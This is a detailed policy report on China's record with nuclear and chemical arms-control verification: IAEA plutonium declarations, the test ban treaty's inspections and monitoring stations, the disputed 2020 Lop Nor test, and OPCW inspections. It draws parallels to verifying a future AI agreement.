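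The declaration is a short table showing how much of the plutonium is at reprocessing plants, in fuel factories, in finished fuel or elsewhere. The guidelines are a political commitment and give the agency no right to check the figures.

China sent its civil plutonium figures for 1998 in December 1999, according to the IAEA, and continued to file declarations for years. It had no separated civil plutonium to report until the end of 2010, when it declared 13.8 kilograms. By the end of 2016 the total was 40.9 kilograms, according to *Countries*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the declared stock was enough for about five. China's military stock, which IPFM estimates at 2.9 tonnes, was about 70 times larger.

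China's last declaration of its civilian plutonium was for 2016. The next was still missing in December 2019, according to IPFM's *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018, later updated). By 2 March 2026 China had failed to submit eight in a row, for 2017 to 2024, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). It does not appear to have explained publicly why it stopped.

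The other eight countries filed declarations for 2024. The United States had skipped 2023 but resumed the following year and included some of the missing data. Japan, whose 44.4 tonnes of plutonium China has described as a potential threat, still declares its stock.

### Fast reactors and reprocessing

China's missing figures matter because it has been building an industry that could separate tonnes of civil plutonium, whereas its last declared stock was only a few dozen kilograms. In 2015 China began work in Gansu province on a reprocessing plant with a planned capacity of 200 tonnes of used fuel a year, and by 2021 it had started a second plant of the same size. About 1% of the used fuel from an ordinary reactor is plutonium, so one such plant could separate roughly 2 tonnes a year, about fifty times the last declared stock.

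Much of this plutonium could fuel fast reactors. The new plutonium that forms in the uranium blanket around a fast reactor's core is particularly suitable for weapons. China has built two large fast reactors, called CFR-600s, at Xiapu on its south-eastern coast. The first began trial operation in 2023 and the second probably did so in autumn 2026, according to *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026). By November 2024, China had also completed a factory in Gansu that can make 20 tonnes of mixed plutonium and uranium fuel a year.

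China has not officially announced that the second reactor is running. Zhang relied on Chinese sources, supported by satellite images of heat from the site. Those images cannot show which reactor is operating, because the two discharge their cooling water through the same outlet.

The Japan Times (2023) reported that US intelligence officials forecast that the first CFR-600 would make weapons-grade plutonium and help China increase its warheads as much as fourfold in twelve years. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig told the paper that the programme might be "purely civilian". Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation estimates that China's civil plants could supply enough plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and about 200 a year from the 2030s. These are estimates of what might be possible if China ignored the political risks, and are not evidence that it is using civil plutonium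 in weapons.

Several facts support the civilian explanation. China announced plans for a civil reprocessing plant in 1987, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, long before its recent nuclear build-up. Russia has supplied the fuel for the first CFR-600, and an industry source told Zhang that the second also uses Russian fuel. Because the project uses Russian fuel and technology, China is obliged not to use the plutonium it produces for military purposes. But neither reactor is among the two plants where the IAEA applies safeguards, so the agency is not checking whether China complies. China could also switch to domestic fuel later, though its obligations over Russian technology would probably remain.

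New declarations would give other governments figures to test, though they would not settle the argument, because China would choose what to count as civil and nobody would check the totals. Analysts could compare the declared stock with the plutonium that the reprocessing plants should have separated and the amount that the fuel factory needed, and a large unexplained gap would be a warning. Without the declarations, they have to estimate both the stock and the flows from satellite images and scattered Chinese publications. They face a similar problem with uranium, because China publishes no official figure for its enrichment capacity. Zhang (2026) estimates in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* that this capacity has roughly doubled since 2020.

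### A real contribution or cheap credit

Supporters of China's protocol can argue that it serves the purpose of the reform, which was to help the IAEA find secret weapons programmes in countries that had promised not to have them. Reports from a major nuclear exporter can help with that. Visits to Chinese laboratories would help less, because China is allowed to have nuclear weapons. Complementary access there would mainly show that China was willing to share the burden of inspection.

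Uribe and colleagues are less impressed and conclude that China's and Russia's public support for the system helps more than the information the two countries provide. That may undervalue reports on sales to countries without protocols, but the IAEA keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders cannot measure their benefit or tell whether a Chinese report has ever exposed a hidden purchase.

Both views can be right. China's protocol probably helps the IAEA monitor other countries, but it is very weak evidence that China would let inspectors choose which places to inspect, since China deleted every clause that would have allowed this.

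The plutonium declarations are a better test of China's willingness to disclose information about itself. They required no visits and were almost no burden while the stock was tiny. China stopped filing them just as its civil plutonium industry began to expand, and it has not resumed. The timing suggests that China wanted to keep the industry's growth private, but this is an inference because China has not explained its decision.

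The protocol is a reasonable precedent for China reporting the AI chips it exports or the data centres it builds abroad. A voluntary yearly figure for its own computing power would be much less dependable, especially if that figure began to reveal something about its military strength.

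## The nuclear test ban treaty and its monitoring stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. China chooses which plants to open under IAEA safeguards, but the test ban would bind it on the same terms as every other member, and inspectors could visit the site where it tested its bombs. The treaty is not in force, and no one can order an inspection until the remaining nine required countries, including China and the United States, ratify it. The treaty's monitoring stations are already running, and China hosts some of them.

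### What China wanted from the treaty

Governments negotiated the treaty in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996. In *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, the Chinese arms-control specialist Zou Yunhua calls these the first important negotiations on a multilateral disarmament treaty that China attended from beginning to end. China had promised in October 1993 to help finish the treaty by 1996. It kept testing during the talks, carried out its last acknowledged test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day.

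In some respects China asked for more monitoring than other countries wanted. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the negotiations, reports that China wanted the new treaty organisation to have its own satellites. These would have made the organisation's members less dependent on American intelligence, which China did not trust. China also proposed about 60 ground sensors to pick up the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The treaty included neither proposal. Only Pakistan backed the satellites, which most delegations thought too expensive, and experts doubted that the sensors could distinguish a bomb from lightning.

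China and the United States disagreed most sharply over what evidence could justify an inspection. The United States wanted to use any information it had, including intelligence from its national technical means, and cited the Iraqi weapons programme that international inspectors had missed. China wanted inspection requests to rest only on the treaty's own monitoring network. It called national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and its ambassador, Sha Zukang, complained of a self-appointed "world police". China also had a recent grievance against American intelligence, which in 1993 had wrongly claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran.

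In September 1995 China declared that it would not accept inspections triggered by national technical means, such as spy satellites, or by "any other information", a phrase that other negotiators were using as a euphemism for intelligence. Many developing countries at first took China's side, because only a few rich states had spy satellites. Russia and most European states would accept some intelligence, though Russia wanted to exclude intercepted communications and informants. Support for China's position then weakened. Iran, which had firmly opposed using such intelligence, proposed in February 1996 that the treaty organisation's staff could consider it as a supplement.

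Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, wrote the compromise into his draft of 28 June 1996. An inspection request may draw on national technical means if they are "consistent with generally recognised principles of international law", which negotiators understood to exclude espionage. Ramaker also stated for the record that inspections would fully respect national sovereignty. China was not satisfied but accepted this.

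China got more of what it wanted on voting. Some negotiators wanted inspections to go ahead unless the treaty's 51-member Executive Council voted to stop them. China wanted each inspection to require approval by two-thirds of the Council, or 34 members. Ramaker proposed a simple majority of 26. Sha said China could not sign on those terms and insisted on negotiating directly with the American delegation. China offered to come down to three-fifths, and the two sides settled on 30 votes, halfway between 26 and 34. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive change to the June draft.

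Inspecting a suspected state requires votes from 30 of the Council's 51 members, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining or voting against it. China had feared that the United States and its allies would dominate the Council. North America and Western Europe have ten seats and Eastern Europe has seven, so even if all 17 members voted together, they would need 13 votes from other regions.

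Johnson describes China's stand on intelligence as "hostage-taking", while Zou presents China as guarding against the abuse of inspections. Both descriptions fit. China threatened not to sign, but it settled for less than it had demanded on both intelligence and voting. Like China, India and Pakistan wanted inspections to be rare, and Israel, an American ally, took a position much closer to China's than to Washington's.

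An AI treaty would raise the same dispute, because a rival would probably use satellites, intercepted messages and informants to find an undeclared data centre. Based on this precedent, China might eventually accept satellite images as grounds for a visit, but it would probably resist the use of intercepts and informants and demand a vote before any visit.

### How an on-site inspection would work

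Any member of the treaty could request an inspection by submitting its evidence and the boundaries of the area it wanted searched. The area could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, a little under two-thirds of Greater London, and measure no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The Council would have 96 hours to vote. If it approved the request, a team of up to 40 inspectors would have to reach the country within six days of the request. No inspector could come from the state that requested the inspection or the state under suspicion.

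Inspectors need to arrive soon after a suspected test because some evidence fades quickly. An underground nuclear explosion causes small aftershocks, which die away, and may leak radioactive gases. One of the most useful, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. China had proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation, followed by up to three weeks to consider the request and prepare. After the full 24 days, only about 4% of the xenon-133 would remain, compared with about 45% after six days.

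Inspectors would begin with the least intrusive methods. For the first 25 days they could fly over the area, look for craters and fresh roads, listen for aftershocks and take samples. They could then use ground-penetrating radar and other tools to look for an underground cavity, unless a majority of the Council voted to stop the inspection. They could drill into the cavity for radioactive debris only if the Council voted to allow it. The inspection could last 60 days, and the Council could extend it by up to 70. China had wanted a maximum of 45 days in all.

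Under managed access, the host could restrict entry to sensitive sites but would have to demonstrate compliance by other means, much as under the chemical weapons treaty. Each restricted site could cover up to 4 square kilometres, and all of them together up to 50, so at least 95% of a full-sized inspection area would stay open. These limits suit a desert test site but would not suit AI, because a single restricted site could cover almost any data centre.

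The treaty also discourages states from using inspections to harass each other. If the Council found a request frivolous or abusive, it could suspend the requesting state's rights as a member or make that state pay for the inspection.

The treaty has no routine inspections. Australia and Canada proposed extra openness at former test sites, but the nuclear-weapon states opposed it. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, can only rehearse inspections until the treaty is in force. It chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has helped negotiate the manual that inspectors would use.

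### Signed in 1996 but not ratified

India blocked agreement on the treaty in Geneva, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China and the United States both signed on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature, but neither has ratified it.

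China helped make the treaty hard to bring into force. Zou reports that China insisted the treaty take effect only after every state thought capable of testing had joined, meaning the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan. Britain and Russia also wanted India bound. The final text went further and required 44 listed states to ratify. By February 2026, 178 states had ratified, but nine of the 44 had not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

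China says it supports the treaty's early entry into force. The government submitted the treaty to China's legislature, the National People's Congress, which has not approved it, and officials have not publicly explained why in detail. In an article for China Daily (2014), one of China's negotiators put much of the responsibility on Washington. The negotiator recalled that the United States had pressed China hard to stop testing and suggested that it had then failed to follow its own logic. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in October 1999.

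China may be waiting for the United States to ratify the treaty first, or it may want to keep the option of testing. It has conducted 45 known tests to America's 1,054, so it has less test data. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) argues that this gives China strong incentives to seek more data for modernising its weapons. The two motives are compatible, since a government that wanted the option of testing would be especially reluctant to give it up before its rival did.

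The United States' failure to ratify the test ban treaty explains China's delay better than fear of inspectors does. If China ratified tomorrow, the treaty would still need eight other states to ratify before it took effect and inspections could begin. Ratifying alone would mainly bind China more firmly to the ban while the United States remained outside. China's delay is therefore weak evidence of its attitude to inspection in particular.

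### China's monitoring stations

The treaty's monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. It combines four methods:

- 170 seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground. The 50 primary stations detect events, and 120 auxiliary stations help to locate and measure them.
- 60 infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound waves from explosions in the air.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.
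- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases. Only these stations can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The laboratories help analyse their samples.

The stations send data to a centre in Vienna, which processes it and shares the results with member states. The centre doesn't declare that anyone has broken the treaty. Most negotiators wanted governments to make that judgement themselves.

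China agreed to host 11 stations and one laboratory. The table combines China's April 2026 report with the list in the CTBTO's *Country Profiles*. Certification means the CTBTO has found that a station meets its technical requirements.

| Facility | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou | Radionuclide | Certified 16 December 2016 |
| Beijing and Guangzhou | Radionuclide | Certified 2017 |
| Hailar and Lanzhou | Primary seismic | Certified 2017 |
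| Kunming | Infrasound | Certified August 2025 |
| Shanghai and Xi'an | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification began October 2025 |
| Baijiatuan (Beijing) and Kunming | Auxiliary seismic | Installed, not certified |
| Beijing | Infrasound | No site chosen |
| Beijing | Radionuclide laboratory | Not certified |

Six of China's 12 facilities are certified. Worldwide, 307 of 337 (91%) were certified in February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). China's account of the unfinished facilities differs from the CTBTO's. The CTBTO lists the Beijing infrasound station as under construction, but China reports that it is still looking for a site. China also counts the laboratory as built, while the CTBTO lists it as planned.

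China signed the test ban treaty twenty years before its first monitoring station was certified. Construction does not explain all of the delay. The Astana Times' *New Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Chief Visits China* reports that in August 2013 the CTBTO's new head, Lassina Zerbo, visited a station that engineers were already installing in Kunming. China hosts two stations in that city. The infrasound station was certified twelve years after Zerbo's visit, and the seismic station still has not been certified.

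Lassina Zerbo made his first official trip as head of the CTBTO to China, and the organization called the relationship one of his priorities. The CTBTO certified China's first monitoring station three years later and four more in 2017, then no others until 2025. China has no facility agreement with the CTBTO, the legal arrangement that covers work on a country's stations. It also has no treaty duty to send data before the treaty takes effect, so the CTBTO has had to rely on persuasion. Neither side appears to have explained publicly why certification stopped for eight years.

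A US State Department report in 2020 criticised China for blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, published by the Polish research institute PISM. A CTBTO spokeswoman confirmed at the time that all five certified Chinese stations had stopped transmitting in 2018, after their certification, but said they had resumed in August 2019 during negotiations over operating contracts. This seems to have been a dispute over terms, but it also shows that a host government can interrupt remote monitoring while leaving the instruments in place.

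Cooperation increased between 2023 and 2025. Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, visited China several times, and in October 2024 China and the CTBTO held a workshop in Beijing for the national centres that use the network's data. The CTBTO certified the Kunming infrasound station in August 2025, and that October Floyd attended a ceremony in China to start certifying the Xi'an and Shanghai stations. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Floyd praised the country for keeping its testing moratorium. The ministry also reports that China has been the second-largest contributor to the CTBTO's budget since 2020 and has always paid in full and on time.

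China took decades to get half of its test-ban monitoring facilities certified, even though remote sensors intrude far less than inspectors do. If an AI agreement relied on power meters or network monitors in Chinese data centres, other governments would want them installed and transmitting before making any concessions in return. A duty to keep sending data, which the test ban cannot yet impose, would probably speed up the process.

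### The dispute over Lop Nor

China tested its nuclear weapons at Lop Nor, in Xinjiang, and American officials have questioned its activity there for years. In 2019 the State Department reported that China had probably carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not conclude that China had broken the test ban. American concerns in 2020 centred on excavation and the pace of work at the site, according to The Strategist's *Revelations of Chinese nuclear tests mark start of a new era*. By 2023 satellite images showed new drilling and construction.

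On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields equal to hundreds of tonnes of ordinary explosive. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

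China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to that announcement just before making the accusation. The accusation was therefore politically useful to the United States, but it could still be true.

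The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on that date. The network can identify explosions with a yield of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything else.

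The same day, the CTBTO confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. It said that both were far smaller than a 500-tonne explosion and that these data alone were not enough to determine the cause with confidence. This is consistent with its first statement, because the network can detect a tremor too weak to identify.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, also found a small signal from the Lop Nor region. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and mainly produces compression waves, while an earthquake usually also produces strong shear (sideways) waves. The signal had strong compression waves, as an explosion would. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar when there is only one good recording, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

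In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of the network's data for weak events that routine processing had missed. The method, which compares new signals with those from 76 known events in the region, found 30 events, including 12 on 22 June. Twenty fell in the same nine hours of the day, compared with about 11 expected by chance, which suggested that many came from mines and other industry. Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear test. The results were automatic and still needed an analyst's review, but they suggest that small tremors are common in the region.

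Satellite images have not helped much either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But the site is large, and a test could have taken place elsewhere on it or left no visible trace.

By a common rule of thumb for hard rock, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of explosive packed tightly underground. Decoupling could make a much larger explosion look that small. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report that estimated decoupling could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock and up to 70 in salt, so a decoupled explosion could have been about 100 to 200 tonnes in rock or up to about 350 tonnes in salt. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake,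 but Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock.

These figures show only that the American account is physically possible. A cavity can hide the shock from a test, but radioactive gases may still escape through cracks in hard rock. Kitov therefore considers thick salt deposits better for concealment.

A test of this size could have been worthwhile. According to the National Academies report, explosions below 100 tonnes could help check a weapon's safety or develop simple low-yield designs, and larger ones could help improve more advanced designs. Rodgers and Bermudez add that China might have been learning to detect other countries' hidden tests, or that a safety experiment might have accidentally produced a nuclear yield.

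OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy, takes the accusation seriously because secret intelligence may support it and because Lop Nor has been so active. When a reporter asked whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings, Yeaw declined to answer.

The public evidence makes a large test on that date very unlikely. It also shows that instruments recorded something near Lop Nor at the time the United States named, but it cannot show whether that was a small nuclear explosion, a chemical one or an earthquake. American intelligence might settle the question, but outsiders have not seen it and so cannot judge it.

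If the treaty had been in force in 2020, inspectors might have detected short-lived gases and aftershocks. Those are long gone, but a cavity and some radioactive debris would probably remain underground, though they would be hard to find. Kitov estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a 1,000-tonne explosion, and inspectors might have to search 1,000 square kilometres for it. The CTBTO's approximate locations for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, so a single inspection area could not include both.

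The United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to learn how to recognise small nuclear tests from a distance, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

The United States and China have also been talking privately. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the talks concerned China's growing arsenal and doubts about its compliance with the test ban. By October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for the exchange. But according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), a source told CNN that China had raised the idea first and that the discussions covered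 American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents.

Rodgers and Bermudez proposed reciprocal visits to the Chinese, American and Russian test sites. A short tour of Lop Nor would be unlikely to reveal what happened there in 2020. Regular visits with agreed instruments could make future tests harder to hide, and China would get the same access in Nevada.

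## Chemical weapons inspections in China

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives foreign inspectors more access in China than any other treaty the country has joined. It bans the weapons for every member, so China has the same duties as Japan or Germany and cannot choose which plants to open, whereas it can with the IAEA. Any other member can also demand a search of any place in China, although none has yet done so.

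China signed the treaty in January 1993. Six months later the United States accused it of shipping ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran.

### The search of the *Yinhe*

The accusation concerned a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993), American officials thought it was carrying thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve gas.

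van Heijst (2018), in *Spy vs Spy*, sets out the recollections of John Tkacik, then a senior China analyst at the US State Department. Tkacik said officials considered the intelligence "solid gold". American diplomats first asked China's foreign ministry whether selling such a chemical to another country would be illegal, and the ministry replied that it would. Tkacik believed the official who handled the question was Sha Zukang, later China's ambassador at the test ban talks. The Americans made the accusation itself only after the ship had left Chinese ports, because they feared that China would otherwise remove the evidence.

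China denied that the chemicals were on board, and President Jiang Zemin repeated the denial to American congressmen. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list but could not open it because the containers were packed too closely together. China at first refused any further search of what it called a sovereign ship. It then offered a check in Dubai, according to The Independent, and finally accepted one led by Saudi Arabia at the Saudi port of Dammam.

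A large American team, including about 23 people from the CIA by Tkacik's count, went to Dammam. They opened the suspect container first and found toys and ballpoint pens. The other containers held nothing forbidden either. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that China's foreign ministry announced the search had proved its denials true.

Tkacik never learned whether China had planted false information or the container had missed the ship. Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme, offered another explanation in 1994. According to the Stanford University News Service, Hua had heard from sources in China that the chemicals were on the original loading list but Chinese customs had barred their export. If that second-hand account is right, American intelligence had detected a real plan to ship the chemicals but missed its cancellation.

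Tkacik recalled that after the *Yinhe* affair, Chinese officials cited it when Americans confronted them with intelligence. This helps explain why China fought so hard in the test ban talks to keep intelligence out of inspection requests. China had a real grievance about the *Yinhe*, but American suspicion of Chinese exporters had some basis. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* describes later American findings that Chinese middlemen had sold such chemicals to Iran. It adds that the United States might hesitate to confront China again without conclusive evidence, so the affair may also have made Washington more cautious.

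### Declarations and routine inspections

The convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 members. Each must declare any chemical weapons it has, any factory that has made them since 1946 and the parts of its chemical industry that could be useful for making them. The treaty sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and also covers plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals. The figures in the table come from the OPCW (2025), except those in the last column, which are the inspectors' working days divided by the number of inspections.

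| Class | What it covers | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin | 28 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol | 229 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as thionyl chloride | 374 | 10 | 10 |
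| Other plants | Ordinary organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 8 |

Small producers do not have to declare their plants, and many declared plants are too small to be inspected. The threshold for inspection is generally ten times the threshold for declaration, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The OPCW decides where its inspectors go. It chooses Schedule 1 and 2 sites according to risk, and Schedule 3 and other plants partly at random, with a weighting that spreads inspections among countries. Schedule 2 plants get at least 48 hours' notice, and their inspections last up to four days. Schedule 3 and other plants get at least five days' notice, and their inspections normally last no more than a day.

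Plant staff brief the inspectors, who then tour the site and compare its equipment and records with the declaration. The inspectors check whether the declared quantities are right and whether the plant is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. They rarely test for this in a laboratory. Six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included sampling and analysis, and none did in 2021 or 2022. Routine chemical inspection is therefore closer to checking a data centre's equipment and logs than to rerunning some of its computations.

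### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out how a government requests a challenge inspection. The accuser and the suspected state should first try to resolve the matter by talking whenever possible, and a member asked for an explanation has ten days to answer. But the accuser can request an inspection without waiting. It must provide the information behind its suspicion, and the article does not exclude intelligence.

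The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council at the same time. The director-general checks that it is complete and passes it to the suspected state. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Even a popular country would struggle to gather that many votes in time. The inspection goes ahead if eleven members decline to vote against it, whereas an inspection under the test ban treaty would need a majority in favour.

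The accuser may ask to send an observer. The host should normally agree, but it can refuse, and the inspectors then record this in their report. Afterwards the Council considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its rights. If the accuser did, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

China accepted challenge inspections but worried that they could be abused. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that nobody should use them to damage security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. China's *Position Paper* (2003), written for the treaty's first review conference, takes the same view. It calls challenge inspection an important deterrent when governments use it properly, but says those who abuse it should bear "political, legal and economic consequences", which goes further than the treaty's financial penalty. It also recommends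 consultation to avoid the confrontation that a formal request would bring.

China fought much harder against such inspections in the test ban talks two years after the *Yinhe* affair. The affair probably contributed, but a nuclear test site is also far more sensitive than a pesticide factory. China also had commercial reasons to accept the chemical treaty. From 2000, treaty members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, so staying out would have hurt China's growing chemical exports.

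### Joining in 1997

China deposited its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The United States ratified it the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024). China's legislature had approved the treaty in 1996, so Beijing may have been waiting for the US Senate, which voted on 24 April. It may also have just wanted to join before the treaty took effect on 29 April. Either way, China accepted its most intrusive inspections when its main rival took on the same duties.

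Fourteen members, including China, declared factories that had once made chemical weapons. China acknowledged a small past weapons programme, which it said it had dismantled before joining, and declared no remaining stockpile. The OPCW keeps most details of such declarations confidential, so outsiders know little about what the Chinese factories made. By the end of 2023 the OPCW's director-general had certified all 97 factories in the 14 countries, 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted to permitted uses.

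China took a considerable step by putting the sites of a past chemical weapons programme under international inspection, which it has not done for its nuclear weapons. But the programme was over by then, so China gave up no weapons that it still relied on.

### How many inspections China has received

China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member, according to the government white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). Of these, 508 were at facilities the government describes as civilian and industrial. The total had passed 726 by July 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025). China's ambassador told the OPCW's Executive Council that China had received more than 540 industry inspections by March 2026, with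 "zero outstanding issue" (Shen, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*).

The larger totals overstate how closely inspectors have looked at China's own conduct, because most of the other 193 inspections up to 2024 concerned weapons that Japan left behind. In April 2023 the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* counted 475 industry inspections and 146 inspections of abandoned weapons. The abandoned-weapons count would have had to rise by 47 in the next 20 months to reach 193, but the OPCW reports only 13 such inspections in China for 2024, so the 193 may include other kinds of visit.

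China has not published a full breakdown of its industry inspections by class. In 2022, when the pandemic still restricted travel, it received 14 inspections at Schedule 2 plants and one at a Schedule 1 site. The treaty lets each member keep one small facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. China's facility belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of its Academy of Military Sciences, and the OPCW made a technical visit there in June 2019. This is the clearest case of China letting international inspectors into its military research. The access is narrow, because China has declared the facility and limits what happens there, but the IAEA has no comparable access in China.

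China has the world's largest chemical industry. For 2022 it declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection. That was about 28% of the world's inspectable sites. But only a little over 10% of industry inspections since 1997 have taken place in China, according to the OPCW (2024).

Between April 2023 and March 2026, China received about 22 industry inspections a year, or about one for every 60 inspectable sites. Worldwide, the 2024 rate was one for every 25. India, whose chemical industry is much smaller, received 383 industry inspections between 1997 and 2024, according to yearly figures from NACWC.

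This gap comes mostly from the treaty. *Facility agreements* (2024), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, states that the convention allows no more than 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants in the United States. The same limit applies to China. Even if every Schedule 1 and 2 site in the world were Chinese, China would still have more than 1,100 plants under this limit, and inspectors would need over 50 years to visit each of them once.

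Under an AI agreement with a similar ceiling, the country with the most data centres, currently the United States, would receive the fewest inspections per site.

The United States started later than other members, receiving its first industry inspection in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. By November 2008 it had received 100, about one a month. The Commerce Department bureau that escorts the inspectors said no company had reported losing confidential business information in any of them (BIS 2008). This is encouraging for AI companies, but such reports would not include thefts that nobody noticed, and a copied model would be worth far more than most chemical recipes.

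China's clean results are less unusual than its diplomats suggest. OPCW inspectors recorded no uncertainties about any country's compliance in their 200 industry inspections in 2024. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declarations. Most of the problems inspectors find are paperwork errors.

### How Chinese companies came to comply

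China began writing domestic rules before it ratified the treaty. The government issued its main regulation on controlled chemicals in 1995, a list of those chemicals in 1996 and detailed rules in 1997, and has since revised all three. Companies need official permission to build a plant for controlled chemicals or to produce, import or export the chemicals. A 2001 amendment to the criminal law made it a crime to endanger the public by illegally making, moving or storing poisonous substances.

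Seventeen government departments meet to coordinate this work, and an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs it from day to day. Provinces have their own offices, as do cities and counties with large chemical industries. These offices issue permits and help companies meet their obligations. Companies file their declarations online. Hong Kong and Macao have separate rules but submit their declarations through the central government.

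Many companies found it hard to tell which of their products the treaty covered. China (2023), a paper for the treaty's fifth review conference, describes training courses for local officials and companies. It also describes a publicly downloadable catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals, which Chinese officials checked with the OPCW's staff and published in 2019. The OPCW's reports suggest that such confusion is common. In 2024 its inspectors arrived at three plants that turned out not to be inspectable because of mistakes in the declarations.

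Other governments also prepare their companies. India sends officials ahead to help plants get ready for inspectors, and by 2008 the US Bureau of Industry and Security had worked with other departments and the chemical industry on 84 assistance visits to American sites. This preparation makes inspections run smoothly, but it also gives a dishonest operator time to hide evidence, which is one reason the treaty includes challenge inspections.

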